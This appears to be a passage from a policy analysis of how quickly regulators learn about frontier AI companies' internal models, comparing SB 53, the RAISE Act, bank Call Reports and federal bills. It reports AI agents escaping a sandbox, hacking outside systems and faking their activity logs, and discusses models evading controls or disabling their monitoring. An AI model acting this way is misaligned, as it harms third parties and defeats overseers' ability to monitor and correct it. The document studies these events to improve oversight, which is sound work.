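The public doesn't know whether any company has sent California a summary. Cal OES has a secure portal for summaries and incident reports, but its page introducing the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, doesn't list the number of filings. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models, but lawmakers removed that requirement late in the process, according to a September 2025 analysis by California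 State Assembly staff.

From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents. The report doesn't have to cover the summaries either, so the public could go years without knowing whether the state is receiving them.

Legislators seem no better informed. At a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). She had just been talking about incident reports, so her remark is not evidence that summaries are missing. By then, each large developer would have owed two summaries on the default schedule, counted from the day the law took effect.

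Some of this vagueness may be temporary. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on how California carries it out. The state has yet to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. On 18 November, the governor's office went further and recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require more incidents to be reported (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

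### Deadlines that start at discovery

Companies must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police, so Cal OES could still learn of the incident two weeks after the police do.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

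- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A company that found a foreign government had copied its best internal model would not have to report this to California as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. This condition is surprising, because a stolen model may cause harm much later and somewhere else. Late in the legislative process, lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm.

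Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the July break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, reports that investigators from METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. Snow spoke before METR published this finding. Cal OES could still argue that the deception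 did not materially increase catastrophic risk, and it has since said that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

If the break-in had been reportable, the total lag would have been u + c, where u is the time the company takes to discover the incident and c is the time it takes to report it. A deadline limits only c. OpenAI says it learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, 12 days after the main attack began, so a report on the last permitted day would have come on 4 August, 27 days after the start. But the company had already detected irregular activity in May. If that counted as discovery, the deadline would have fallen on 15 June at the latest, more than three weeks before the main attack. What OpenAI saw in May may not yet have amounted to an incident, but the deadline shifts by at least 50 days depending on what "discovering" means. The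 EU's code avoids some of this uncertainty by counting from when a company has good reason to suspect its model.

Incidents during internal use can go unnoticed until a company looks for them. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and the models took the real systems for part of the exercise. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber policy at Anthropic, described the search at the August hearing, as transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

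Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a footnote in the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). If the three cases had been reportable, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline however old they were. A supervisor would have struggled to find the cases before Anthropic did. If each case was in one log, an inspector who read 1,000 logs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

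When the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company also has no reason to look for incidents, because a search can create a duty to report and a company that doesn't search won't miss a deadline. SB 53 partly corrects for this by requiring the company to explain in its framework how it identifies incidents, and to do what it wrote there. An incident report must also give the date of the incident, which lets Cal OES calculate u + c. But the report doesn't have to include the date of discovery, so Cal OES can tell from it how old the incident is but not whether the company met its deadline.

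New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text is now substantially identical to California's, according to Maheshwari and colleagues, and it also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. The main difference for the information lag is that companies must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. This shortens c by 12 days and does not change u, so a report on the July break-in could have arrived after 15 days instead of 27. Illinois has enacted a third law built on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

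### Two proposals for the contents

In 2026 two groups of researchers tried to specify what a "summary" should include. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a common standard in April. A single report that follows it is meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice.

The standard centers on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model is acceptably safe. The argument must separately address a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the company assesses means (whether the model or person could do serious harm without anyone noticing), motive (whether they are inclined to) and opportunity (whether access controls and monitoring would leave them a chance). Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments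 based on a lack of means to fail first, because models keep improving.

A company following the standard would decide when to report by asking three questions:

1. Does the system pose a higher risk than anything the company has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or come from a new training method that makes its goals harder to check.
2. If so, does it undermine the previous safety case? The company then has 14 days to send an update, whose depth depends on how much has changed.
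3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? A short report may then be enough, largely repeating the previous one.

For Mythos Preview, a 14-day deadline from the start of internal use would have fallen on 10 March, 28 days before the announcement. The quarterly report is meant to catch small changes that add up. Together, the deadline and the quarterly report resemble the 15-day event notice and the Call Report for US banks. They also have a similar weakness, since the company decides whether its own safety case still holds and may sincerely believe that it does.

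Charnock and colleagues focus on what a company should disclose. They define internal deployment differently, to cover any model doing privileged work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This closes a gap in the other standard, because a model already on sale may become much more dangerous when a company lets it edit training code. However, Maheshwari and colleagues would also cover a public model with expanded access if that raised the risk.

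Their list covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If a company will not disclose everything, they would start with four questions:

- What concerning behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How far do internal models differ in ability from public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

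Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. That ranking makes sense for judging how safe a deployment is, but it is unfortunate for measuring the information lag, because a supervisor cannot calculate the lag without knowing when use began. Companies could probably add this information with little extra work, since the paper expects them to draw up an inventory of their internal models anyway before they can report on them.

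### The risks of disclosure

Some of this information could be misused, since details of monitoring systems might show an attacker or a misaligned model how to avoid them. Maheshwari and colleagues would therefore put everything about dishonest employees in a separate confidential annex. They also want companies to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could gain access to the reports.

Another concern, which Charnock and colleagues note, is that competitors who see a sudden shift of computing power towards internal use could infer that a new model is coming, and might speed up their own automated research. Companies could give such figures only to regulators or trusted evaluators, or publish them after a delay.

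Protecting a company from embarrassment is harder. A report that reveals weak controls may alarm the regulator and lead to enforcement, even if the report is confidential. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies under pressure to disclose may examine themselves less closely so that they have less to report. SB 53 makes this easy because it requires a company to summarize only the assessments it has made. Disclosure could also lower standards if companies cite a rival's weaker controls to justify their own.

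Charnock and colleagues accept that an outsider may be unable to verify a report, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because the written record could be used against them later. This is probably right about outright lies. The argument is weaker for optimistic judgements, which are hard to disprove even afterwards and which SB 53 excuses if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Bank supervisors deal with the same difficulty by reading the loan files.

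### Reports that companies chose to publish

The public can at least measure the delay in voluntary reports. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed it in May. METR also produced the first assessment of internal deployment across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to Charnock and colleagues. The assessment covers February and March and came out on 19 May.

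In the table, ranges allow for reports whose exact day of publication is unclear.

| Report | What it covers | Published | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's risk report | Its models up to February 2026 | February 2026 | At most 27 days for anything that happened in February |
| Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview | A model in internal use from 24 February | By 27 April | At most 62 days from first internal use |
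| METR's cross-company report | February and March | 19 May | 49 to 107 days |
| METR's review of the February report | Anthropic's February report | May | 62 to 119 days after the report |
| Anthropic's next risk report | Its models on 15 July | August | 17 to 47 days |
| METR's review of the August report's section on automated research | Its models on 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |

A change at a random moment in February or March would have been 78 days old on average when METR's cross-company report appeared. This is close to the Call Report's average lag of 75.5 days, even though METR had to negotiate access to four companies and study their models, while banks fill in a familiar form. But banks file again three months later. A change at one of the AI companies on 1 April fell outside METR's report, and no rule sets a date for the next one.

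Anthropic's February report could have covered at most the first five days of Mythos Preview's internal use. If the company had then waited three months for its next report, it would have missed the whole period before the announcement. It published a separate update on the model instead, which is roughly what Maheshwari and colleagues want every company to do.

Outside review added the most time. METR's review of the February report came out at least three weeks after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model, so part of its judgement was already out of date. The reviews were still worth having, because METR questioned the evidence behind Anthropic's staff survey and, in the autumn, judged that the company might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds. An unreviewed quarterly summary would have reached the state sooner, but without either finding.

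A reviewer inside the company may find problems faster. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. He tested the systems as they were at the time, much as a bank examiner reads current loan files.

### Beside the Call Report

| | Call Report | Internal-use summary under SB 53 |
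| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting interval | Three months, on fixed dates | Three months, or another schedule the company chooses |
| Filing delay | 30 days for most banks | None stated, because there is no reference date |
| Quantities | The same items for banks using the same form, under common definitions | None specified |
| Verification | Automated checks, then examiners on site | No stated duty to review, and no inspections |
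| Penalties | Federal fines that can build up daily for late or false reports | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues |
| Thresholds with fixed consequences | Five capital categories | None |

The two reports differ least in their interval. They differ more in their penalties, because the bill's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for even the smallest company that must file a summary. Late amendments reduced that maximum from $10 million. Still, a company defending a misleading summary in court would probably fear the publicity and the release of its internal documents more than the fine.

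AI supervision has an advantage over bank supervision because there are far fewer AI companies than banks. If six AI companies each sent four summaries a year, one official could read all 24 closely. At 14 days each, this would take 336 days, so the official would be busy 92 per cent of the time, and long queues could form if summaries arrived irregularly. Two readers could keep up and also ask the companies questions.

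With so few companies, however, nobody can use past failures to estimate how much a given figure matters, as GAO could for bad loans. The companies also report different figures. OpenAI reports the share of delegated tasks that agents finish unaided, and Anthropic reports the share of its research and development work that Claude leads. Anthropic also published a survey in which staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. A supervisor with all three figures couldn't tell which company had automated more of its research.

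### The schedule or the missing quantity

Suppose California set a threshold for task length and companies reported every three months with no filing delay. If task length doubles every 129 days, a model's task length would on average be 1.3 times the threshold, and at worst 1.6 times, by the time the state learned of the crossing. The choice of measure can matter far more than this delay. In Naam's comparison, task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work. That is about five doublings, or 650 days of growth. Two companies with the same model could therefore report crossing the threshold almost two years apart, even if they reported daily and each used a defensible measure.

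For a trigger based on ability, then, the lack of an agreed measure is a bigger weakness than the quarterly schedule, and it will take longer to fix. Charnock and colleagues suggest scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, public tests of research engineering and programming, but admit that the best models may be approaching the maximum scores. Some of the indicators that Maheshwari and colleagues list would not reach a ceiling in this way, such as the share of real software tasks that a model can complete in the company's own code, and the computing power spent on AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones.

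The easiest of their indicators to audit may be the ratio of spending on running models for AI research to researchers' salaries, because both figures come from the company's accounts. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth a little over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October. If a researcher cost the company $4,000 per working day, the ratio would have risen from about 0.15 to 0.6. But a price cut could lower the ratio even as agents did more work, so a supervisor would have to hold the prices in the calculation constant. The ratio measures how much a company relies on AI, which is only loosely related to how dangerous its models are.

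Banking shows the risk of relying on a single figure. The capital ratio is precisely defined and has fixed consequences, yet it did not reflect Silicon Valley Bank's losses. A bad standard for AI might be worse than none if companies trained their models to stay just under it. Several figures would be harder to manipulate than one, especially if companies also reported in writing what the figures leave out.

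The simplest fact a supervisor needs is that a new model is in use. Companies can report a model's name and the day staff began working with it without agreeing on a measure of ability. The main weakness in reporting this fact is the schedule, because a quarterly summary often arrives only after the model's release. SB 53 also doesn't clearly require the summary to mention the model.

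## Ways to shorten the lag

A short message is enough to report a model's name and the date staff began using it, so a company could send one that same day or even in advance. Such a notice would serve the same purpose as the 15-day notice of material events in banking. Legislators and researchers have also proposed permanent supervision inside the companies, outside audits and closer tracking of how AI speeds up AI research, each of which would shorten a different part of the delay.

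### Notice before a model goes into use

An event notice removes the wait for the next reference date and nearly all of the filing delay, because the company has little to prepare. Verification and decision still take as long as before. If they take 14 and 30 days, as assumed earlier, a supervisor notified on the first day of internal use can act on day 44, which is two days too late if the company releases the model on day 42. The notice must arrive 44 days before internal use begins for the supervisor to be ready on the first day.

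The reporting standard by Maheshwari and colleagues comes close to such a duty, although it gives companies 14 days to report a change. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations went further by asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". That could work only if somebody told the examiners that a model was nearly ready.

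The main weakness of a notice triggered by an event is that the company decides whether the event has happened. If the trigger is a test result, the company can also avoid it by testing less. A rule could deal with this by fixing when companies must test, for example after a set number of weeks or a set amount of further training. The date on which staff start using a model is harder to evade because it doesn't depend on any assessment, and a company that hid it would need every employee who knew, which may be hundreds of people, to keep quiet.

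### Defining the event

Models change continuously, so the rule has to define which changes trigger the reporting duty. Companies already distinguish some stages themselves; for example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI treats internal deployment as a separate stage. But if the duty depended on a company's own definition, the company could give one team access at a time and never reach "wide" use.

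A numerical threshold would be harder to interpret loosely. A company might have to give the notice before more than 50 people outside the training team use a model for real work, or before agents run it for more than a set number of hours a week. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but a company can easily tell whether it is about to cross one.

Later improvements need a different rule, since many small changes can each look immaterial but add up to a large one. The supervisor can account for this by measuring change since the last notice rather than since the last version. Suppose a company must send a new notice whenever the length of task its best internal model can complete reaches k times the level in the previous notice. If task length doubles every D days, a notice is due every D × log₂(k) days. With D at 129 days and k at 1.5, that is every 75 days, or about five notices per company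 a year. If progress were twice as fast, notices would be due every 38 days without a change to the rule, while quarterly reports would still be 91 days apart.

The company finds out that it has passed the level only when it runs a test, so the information lag depends on the testing interval instead of the reporting interval. If the company tests every 30 days and takes five days to send the notice, the lag averages 20 days and is at most 35.

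Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. In the earlier example, a model with a true time horizon of 6 hours had about a 30 per cent chance of measuring above a threshold of 8.4 hours. Three independent tests would give at least one false crossing 66 per cent of the time. Waiting for a second result to confirm the first would cut the chance of a false alarm from any given pair of tests to 9 per cent, but would add another 30 days. Tests that reuse the same tasks share some of their errors, so both effects would be weaker.

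A model's permissions matter as much as its abilities, and a list of permissions that require notice is probably better than a threshold. A rule could require a company to notify supervisors before it lets a model edit training code, change the systems that monitor it, or start large training runs without approval. Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment, which covers any model doing privileged work, would be a reasonable starting point.

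Incidents can also trigger notices, but the notice sometimes comes late because of how an incident is defined. California's definition generally requires death, injury or other catastrophic harm. A House draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but it left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls. A definition that covered both this deception and incidents without actual harm would give more warning than either.

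### Supervisors who stay all year

Even a good notice contains only what the rule requires. Wills proposes letting supervisors request any other information they need, sit in on internal meetings and question staff without first opening an investigation. Wills expects supervisors to learn this way about capabilities a company has not publicised and about its own use of AI tools. Under the proposal, Congress would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision.

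A team in regular contact with a company hardly has to wait for a report, and it can start asking questions before the company has written one. The team can also verify answers quickly by checking them against documents and other people's accounts. Wills would also speed up decisions by giving supervisors discretion to offer informal advice, require changes to a model, delay its deployment or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

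Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, treats this much discretion as a last resort. It sets three conditions: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve the aim. The case for the first condition is strong for internal use, because standard forms work in banking when everyone agrees on what to count, and nobody yet agrees on that for AI. Whether supervision can achieve the aim is more doubtful. Silicon Valley Bank's dedicated supervisory team found serious weaknesses within 78 days, but supervisors then took 288 days to lower the bank's rating.

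Wills suggests that supervisors start with guidance and escalate only if they need to. That is fair to the company, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also escalated step by step and ran out of time. A supervisory team could avoid some of this delay if it had authority to impose small, reversible restrictions, such as suspending one of a model's permissions for a week, while its superiors considered larger ones.

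Supervisors can monitor a company continuously without being based in its offices. British bank supervisors, for example, mostly work from their own building. Continuous supervision depends more on having the same people follow one company closely, hear from it often and be free to ask questions at any time. Supervisors of an AI company would still need to be on site for some work, such as examining a model's weights, which should not leave the premises.

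Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because companies would still decide what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy that would show these choices without dictating them. This might save a resident team time by helping it see which judgements to question first.

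### Three bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside US companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Under the draft, evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

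Requiring a model to pass a test before internal use shifts the delay from the supervisor to the company. A company that only has to inform its supervisor can use the model while the supervisor reads and decides, whereas a company whose model must pass a test first has to wait. Waiting is much safer if the danger comes from what the model does in internal use, but it doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist.

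The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, limit how fast a company's capabilities or its inputs to AI development may grow. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To tell whether a company was keeping to such a limit, CAISI would need evaluators inside the company or very frequent data.

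The other two bills rely on independent verification organisations instead of government evaluators. Senator Adam Schiff was due to introduce the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would do little about models that companies don't plan to release, unless the verifiers also look at internal use. But in September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

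The FRONTIER Act provides for independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The stated purpose of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, covers the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment, so auditors could in principle examine internal models. Hashim and colleagues still call the Act the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards.

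Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If SAFE became law on 1 January 2027, the later measures would begin in July 2028. Over those 18 months, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about 19-fold if METR's doubling time held. If the testing and reporting duties are among the later measures, the government could stop a model during that period but would have no new way of learning that it should. Hashim and colleagues give no start dates for MONITOR or FRONTIER. All three bills would first have to pass both houses.

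A testing rule can achieve little, even when it is in force, if the testers are too busy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release but let the company release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose a test takes 14 days on average, with the random variation assumed in the earlier queue example, and each company submits a new model about every 75 days. A testing team would miss a 30-day deadline 17 per cent of the time if it served one company and 39 per cent of the time if it served three.

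### Auditors with no date to finish

On the evidence so far, outside auditors will arrive sooner than government evaluators. Six companies have agreed to hire them by the end of 2026 under an accord that the White House announced in September. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted after meeting the administration's AI task force:

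| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those controls and, if possible, have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary and auditors have no deadline, so the information lag from these audits has no upper limit. The pledges also don't include sending the findings to the government, so supervisors may never see them. The companies could solve both problems by specifying in their contracts a completion date and a public body that gets a copy.

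Audits mainly shorten verification, because somebody with access has already checked the company's claims. They don't by themselves shorten the reporting interval. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, FRONTIER's predecessor would have required audits twice a year by licensed verification organisations. If each audit took 30 days, the supervisor would learn of a randomly timed change an average of 121 days after it happened, which equals the worst case for the Call Report. Thirty days may well be too few, since METR needed far longer to review a single section of Anthropic's August risk report.

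Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, evaluators who find an imminent risk of certain kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Because the 72 hours start only when the assessment ends, an evaluator who noticed the danger on day 2 of a 30-day assessment could wait until day 33 to report it. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good reason to suspect the danger would move the deadline to day 5, but would also cause some false alarms.

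The duty also covers only a few dangers. According to the same article, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or badly hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A supervisor would want to know about many dangers long before they became imminent. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) does credit the draft with good security provisions and with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

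The decision could take longer than the audit. To block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The court wouldn't defer to either, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company seeking protection from a capricious government that has targeted it. This seems a fair explanation for the court's role, given the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. After the criticism, an Anthropic official promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

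The strongest doubt about auditors is over who chooses and pays them. Anthropic's draft lets companies pay their auditors as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, and it lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule doesn't prevent this, because a company can hire a more lenient auditor next time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. If that body also assigned auditors to companies, auditors would no longer get more work by being lenient.

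A government-run assessment would avoid the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry, since there are only about five frontier companies. The main argument for private auditors is that they could start now.

### Data without a written report

Computers already record how much processing power each model uses and how often monitoring tools raise an alert. They could send these figures to a supervisor every day, much as some large banks send daily figures on their cash and funding. The reporting interval would fall to a day and the filing delay to a day or less. Verification might take longer, because unusual figures would arrive without an explanation.

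Two recent proposals would create a use for such data. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic already collect figures on their use of AI in their own research, and they could release some of these automatically.

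Data on a company's computing can show that it has started a large training run or moved resources from customers to research, and may reveal an undisclosed model. Willison guessed from a rise in agent spending that OpenAI's staff had begun using GPT-6 Astra. A supervisor with daily data could have noticed that rise within days, but would still have had to ask OpenAI for the cause, since ordinary growth could have produced a similar rise.

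A company-wide total for computing use can hide a large change in the use of one model. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the computing power that Astra-class work lost went to other models, so the company's total would have fallen by only about 9 per cent of what that work had been using. Figures for each model would have shown the change clearly. Computing figures don't show what a model is allowed to do, whether it is deceiving anyone, or whether someone has copied its weights, since copying takes hardly any processing power.

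Even with faster reporting, a supervisor has to wait for enough incidents to occur before it can tell that their rate has changed. Suppose incidents occur at random and the supervisor wants to notice when the rate has doubled. If it counts incidents over a period in which the old rate would produce nine on average, and raises the alarm at 15 or more, it will notice a doubling about 79 per cent of the time. If the rate hasn't changed, it will raise a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. The period is less than a day for minor alerts that normally occur ten times a day, but nine months for serious incidents that normally occur once a month, even if the company sends a new count every hour.

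A rising count may also be good news. After OpenAI disclosed its July break-in, Anthropic searched its own logs and found three old cases. An automatic feed would have shown an increase just when the company was looking hardest. A supervisor that punished the increase would discourage companies from searching, so it makes more sense to use such counts to decide what to ask about. Penalties could depend on what the company did after it learned of a case.

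Software could make the volume of data more manageable by picking out the figures that people need to read. Six companies that each sent 20 indicators a day would produce 43,800 figures a year. If the software flagged any figure with less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring in normal conditions, it would raise about 438 false alarms a year. A limit of one in 10,000 would reduce that to about four, but the software would miss smaller changes. The supervisor would still need a few people who understood each company well enough to know which changes had an innocent cause.

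### Staff, secrets and capture

All four arrangements need expert staff, but in very different numbers. At about five event notices per company a year, six companies would send about 29. If each notice took 14 days to handle, they would keep two people partly busy. Permanent supervision needs far more staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US banking groups. At the same ratio, six AI companies would need 90 to 120 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $27 million to $36 million a year.

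That is about three times CAISI's whole budget, but it is small compared with the companies' revenue, and Congress has considered more. The June House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Hiring specialists would probably be harder than finding the money, since the companies want the same people and can pay them much more. Wills replies that a government can offer them a share in important decisions. This may attract some, but the offer is weaker if those decisions take months to clear.

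Some remedies carry a greater risk of leaks than others. An event notice contains little beyond a name, a date and a few permissions. From daily computing figures for each model, a competitor could infer that a new one is coming. A resident team might see the weights, the training methods and the weak points in a company's security. Wills accepts that this would make the supervisor itself a target for hackers. Keeping the most sensitive material on the company's premises removes much of this risk, but an official could still leak what they know or take a job with a rival.

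The pay gap also makes capture more likely, because an official who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason to be gentle with it now. Bank and nuclear regulators limit this with measures such as moving staff between companies every few years, making them wait before joining a firm they supervised, and comparing several firms on the same subject. A rotated official must learn a new company from the beginning, but the bank evidence suggests that the tradeoff is worthwhile. Examiners varied in strictness, yet large banks that received more attention still took less risk. Auditors whom a company can replace would be under more direct pressure than officials who might want a job there later.

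Officials with wide discretion can also be too harsh, or harsh only to companies they dislike. SAFE's sponsors promise due process alongside civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Due process protects companies but takes time. A law could limit the conflict between protection and speed by letting a restriction take effect at once and expire after a few weeks unless a court extended it. The company would still get its hearing, but the model would be out of use while both sides prepared.

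### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a company starts using a model internally on day 0 and releases it on day 42. On day 20 it lets the model edit training code. This change is a harder test than the start of internal use, because no launch or announcement goes with it. The calculation below uses these assumptions:

- The supervisor needs 14 days to verify what it learns and 30 to decide, unless stated otherwise.
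- Under the existing type of rule, the company sends a quarterly summary with no filing delay, and the summary mentions the change.
- With an event notice, the company reports the change on the day it happens.
- A resident team hears of the change the same day and verifies it in three days.
- An outside auditor starts a 30-day audit every 182 days and reports three days after finishing it. The supervisor accepts the findings without checking them again.
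- Automatic data arrive daily, one day after the date they describe. They show that something has changed but not what, so verification takes the full 14 days.
- Harm would follow the change after a year on average, with the same chance each day.

All times run from the change on day 20 and are averages where the timing is random.

| Arrangement | Supervisor learns | Supervisor acts | Chance that harm comes before action | Supervisor acts if it decides in 7 days |
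| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly summary | 45.5 days | 89.5 days | 22% | 66.5 days |
| Event notice | Same day | 44 days | 11% | 21 days |
| Resident team | Same day | 33 days | 9% | 10 days |
| Outside auditor | 124 days | 154 days | 34% | 131 days |
| Automatic data | 1.5 days | 45.5 days | 12% | 22.5 days |

Release comes 22 days after the change. If the decision takes 30 days, even the resident team acts 11 days after release. If it takes seven days, the resident team acts 12 days before release, the event notice allows action one day before release, and automatic data lead to action half a day after release on average.

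The auditor does badly here because the table measures only speed. Audits are slow to reveal a change, but they are a good way to find errors in a company's account of it. For example, a quarterly summary might describe the new permission as routine, and an auditor who tested it might find that the model could disable its own monitoring.

The table also assumes that every arrangement detects the change, which is optimistic. If the company considers the permission immaterial half the time and sends no notice, the supervisor finds out in those cases only from the next quarterly summary, and the average time until action rises from 44 to about 67 days. If a resident team overlooks the change half the time, its average rises from 33 to about 56 days. With both company notices and a resident team, the average is about 44 days if their failures are independent. In reality, their failures would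 often coincide, since a change that seems trivial to the company may seem trivial to the team too.

The start of internal use is easier. A notice 14 days ahead would let the supervisor act on day 30, 12 days before release, even with the slow decision. Under a rule like SAFE's, the company could not use the model until the evaluators had finished. If they began when the model was ready, the company would wait 33 days with a resident team and a 30-day decision, or 10 days with a seven-day decision. At METR's growth rate, the length of task the best models can complete would grow by about 19 per cent during the longer wait and 6 per cent during the shorter one.
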